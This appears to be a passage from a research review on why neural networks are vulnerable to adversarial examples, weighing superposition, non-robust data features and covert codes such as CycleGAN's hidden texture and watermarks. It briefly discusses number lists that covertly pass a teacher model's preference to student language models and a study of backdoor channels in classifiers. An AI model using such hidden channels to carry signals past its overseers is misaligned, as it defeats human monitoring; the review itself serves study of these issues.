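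Compressing a network's activations is not enough to create superposition. Bereska and colleagues took small transformers that reverse or sort sequences and compressed their activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. The networks never represented more effective features than they had dimensions. Once they reached that limit, further compression made them lose features and eventually fail at the task. The likely reason is that these tasks use most of their features on every input, so overlapping features would constantly interfere.

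Adversarial training can also either increase or reduce crowding. In experiments on small images of digits and clothing, Bereska and colleagues found that it as much as doubled the number of effective features with two classes and cut the number by up to 60% with ten. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features regardless of the number of classes, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. As with ResNet-18, the increases are hard to reconcile with the idea that crowding is the main source of vulnerability.

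Stevinson and colleagues point out that the amount of compression doesn't determine which attacks will work, because two output layers can compress the same number of classes into the same number of dimensions and still have entirely different patterns of interference.

Crowding is also a poor guide to whether people can read individual neurons. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches neurons off, reduced the number of effective features by up to half. But earlier work that Bereska and colleagues cite found that dropout makes each neuron respond to more features. They suggest that the network stores each feature in several neurons as a backup, which leaves room for fewer features. If so, a network can become less crowded while its neurons become harder to read. That would weaken the common-cause hypothesis, although the two results come from different networks.

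### Patterns that predict the answer but escape people

Faint patterns in the training data explain why many attacks on image classifiers transfer between models, and why a classifier can learn from perturbed images with shifted labels. They may also explain why lists of animals influence language models, since several models responded to the same lists.

Patterns in the data don't explain the codes that networks invent. Real maps lack the fine texture that CycleGAN adds to its generated maps, so the generators cannot have learned it from real ones. HiDDeN learns a different watermark with each set of starting weights, which would be strange if the code reflected a pattern in photographs. The number lists that transmit a preference for owls work reliably only on student models that share the teacher's base model.

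Even for classifiers, researchers disagree about whether fragility comes from the pattern itself or from how a network stores it. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to the data. Stevinson and colleagues reply that the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether the direction that represents it interferes with the directions that determine the network's answer.

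The two accounts predict different perturbations. An attack on a non-robust feature should add something that natural images of the target class also contain, whereas an attack on interference should activate features in combinations that natural images never produce. The shifted-label experiment is good evidence that some attacks exploit real patterns. Nakkiran's non-transferring attacks must exploit something else, which may or may not be interference.

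### What is true by definition

Part of the link between covert codes and attacks requires no experiment. Let $H$ be the set of changes to an input $x$ that people fail to notice. A network $f$ can read an invisible signal only if some such change alters its output:

$$f(x+\delta) \ne f(x) \quad\text{for some } \delta \in H.$$

Any network that decodes an invisible code must be sensitive to changes in its input that people can't see. Invisible adversarial examples require the same sensitivity. The decoder's sensitivity follows from the definition of an invisible code, so no experiment could show otherwise.

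Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, describe a condition that both hidden pictures and universal perturbations meet. When a faint pattern is added to a photograph, a person still sees the photograph, but the network responds much as it would to the pattern alone. This similarity is weak evidence that the two techniques have the same cause, because engineers optimised both to meet the condition.

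One difference between the definitions is that an adversarial example has to produce a wrong output, while a decoder that reads a hidden message is working as intended. A detector is right when it finds a company's mark on the company's own image, but if a forger copies that mark onto another photograph, the detector responds to much the same signal and is wrong. Whether adding the mark counts as an attack depends on who added it, which the decoder cannot always identify.

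The definitions also leave open how large a change the attacker needs, whether the attacker can find it, and how much of the output it controls. The sensitivity bound derived for CycleGAN partly answers the first question, but the others require experiments. The argument also doesn't work in reverse, since a network can respond to invisible changes even when no information is stored in them.

A similar overlap affects the common-cause hypothesis. If "illegible" means that a network relies on cues people cannot perceive, then illegibility and invisible attacks are both forms of disagreement with human perception, and some correlation between them is inevitable. Conflicting definitions of "non-robust" can make this worse. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes features as non-robust if people cannot comprehend them. The formal definition by Ilyas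 and colleagues does not mention people, and requires only that a small change can destroy the feature's correlation with the label. Treating the two definitions as equivalent assumes a link between illegibility and vulnerability to small changes, when that link still needs to be tested.

The line between what people notice and what they miss is also not fixed. Buckner describes a study in which perturbed images fooled people who saw them only briefly. In another, people guessed which labels a network had given to seemingly meaningless images, and they did much better than chance on most types of image.

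In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, a fixed rule determines the correct answer, so the task doesn't depend on human judgement. Attacks still worked, which means at least some of them cause real errors by the network rather than disagreements with people.

### Are these features artefacts or knowledge?

Buckner argues that the debate over non-robust features has relied too much on a choice between noise and signal. The features predict labels in new data, so they aren't random noise, but they might be artefacts rather than real properties of the objects in the pictures. An artefact is something the method of observation introduces, and it can still be informative. For example, a lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light source is, although there was no flare in the scene.

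But a feature that people can't perceive isn't necessarily an artefact. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see striking contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. A network might likewise detect something real that people miss.

Whether the features are artefacts or knowledge affects how much networks lose when engineers make them robust and readable. Removing artefacts might sacrifice little of lasting value once engineers find a better training method. But if the features are knowledge, a network that uses only what people can perceive will have to give up some real accuracy.

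Buckner proposes three ways to investigate:

- Classify the features and find out which design choices produce them. Goh's "ensembles", for example, are sets of individually useless features that become useful when combined.
- Look for the same feature with many different methods, as sociologists do when they have no method they fully trust.
- Test whether the feature helps people control the thing they are studying. If a pattern that a network finds in proteins also lets scientists produce a chosen fold, it is probably not an artefact.

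Li and colleagues later ran a close version of the test with many training methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, robust features kept at least 67% of their usefulness under every method, while non-robust features kept as little as 13%. Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor pattern, which can also predict a label without meaning anything. By this test, non-robust features look more like artefacts of learning from labels.

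But the test works only if the other methods could have detected the feature. If a bird had markings visible only in ultraviolet, nearly everyone who looked at it would wrongly agree that its plumage was plain. Li and colleagues' result therefore makes it less likely that non-robust features are knowledge, but doesn't settle the question.

The test of control is harder to apply to photographs. Changing a faint pattern in a picture of a dog changes the classifier's answer without changing the actual dog, but so does painting over the ears in the picture. A proper test would change the animal or the lighting and check whether the pattern changed as predicted. Buckner also thinks requiring control may be too strict for some sciences.

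CycleGAN's hidden texture is easier to classify as an artefact because, although it reveals details of the original photograph, it exists only because the generators put it there. Even so, Buckner points out that what counts as an artefact depends on people's purposes, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately. A texture like CycleGAN's is a defect in a map but can be added on purpose as a watermark.

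### Evidence against a single cause

The linear digit classifier that Szegedy and colleagues attacked was vulnerable without a covert code or superposition, although it could rely on faint patterns in the data. Nakkiran's network for telling black images from white ones was vulnerable even though its data contained no such patterns. None of the three proposed causes explains both cases well, except in the very general sense that training did not constrain how either model responded to slightly altered inputs.

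Removing one suspected cause often leaves the vulnerability in place. On the Google Maps data, CycleGAN stayed almost as sensitive to noise after its reconstructions stopped depending on slight colour differences. Vision transformers stayed vulnerable after a wider bottleneck removed most of the interference in their last layer. SAM made adversarial bugs rarer but did not protect predictive features. These results are hard to explain by a single cause, although each experiment may have removed only part of what it targeted.

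Readable structure isn't necessarily safe either. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) reports that attackers can exploit the ordinary directions an image classifier learns for telling its classes apart. Interpretability researchers use similar directions to represent concepts that people understand. The result suggests that understanding what a direction represents is not enough to protect it. It does not show that readable directions are easier to attack through inputs alone, because the attacker in this study could also alter the model.

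Many of the cases share a simpler mechanism: small effects add up when an attacker chooses them and mostly cancel when they are random. This is why stacked cues work, and it also applies to non-robust features and interference. If a score gives $n$ inputs equal weight, chosen changes have about $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of random ones, or about 443 times for a 256 by 256 colour image. The mechanism doesn't explain a prompt with only one linked number.

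Many small effects can add up to make a model vulnerable without making it hard to read, since a list of equal weights is easy to read. Stevinson and colleagues add that the adding up of small effects doesn't explain why a network is sensitive in some directions and not others. Superposition and patterns in the data may each partly explain this.

### Why interpretability and robustness still look closely linked

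Substantial evidence also links interpretability to robustness. Bereska and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Räuker, Ho, Casper and Hadfield-Menell for the idea that the two could be "two sides of the same coin". Adversarially trained networks have recognisable gradients, and some interpretability methods also make networks harder to attack. One of these methods penalises large gradients, and another, borrowed from biology, makes neighbouring units suppress each other.

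This pattern would be a surprising coincidence if robustness and interpretability were unrelated. They may have a common cause in the network's features. Another possibility is that regularisation improves each separately, since many of these methods are forms of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data in overly complicated ways. The dropout results suggest that the effect depends on the method, because dropout is also a form of regularisation but seems to make individual neurons harder to interpret.

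Whatever its cause, an adversarial example also reveals something that a network responds to, even if people struggle to describe it. A good account of a network's internals should let researchers predict which attacks will work. Stevinson and colleagues could predict attacks on their toy networks almost exactly from the geometry. An explanation that cannot predict a network's failures is probably missing something important, so attacks are a useful test of interpretability research. Better interpretability tools could therefore help attackers as well as defenders.
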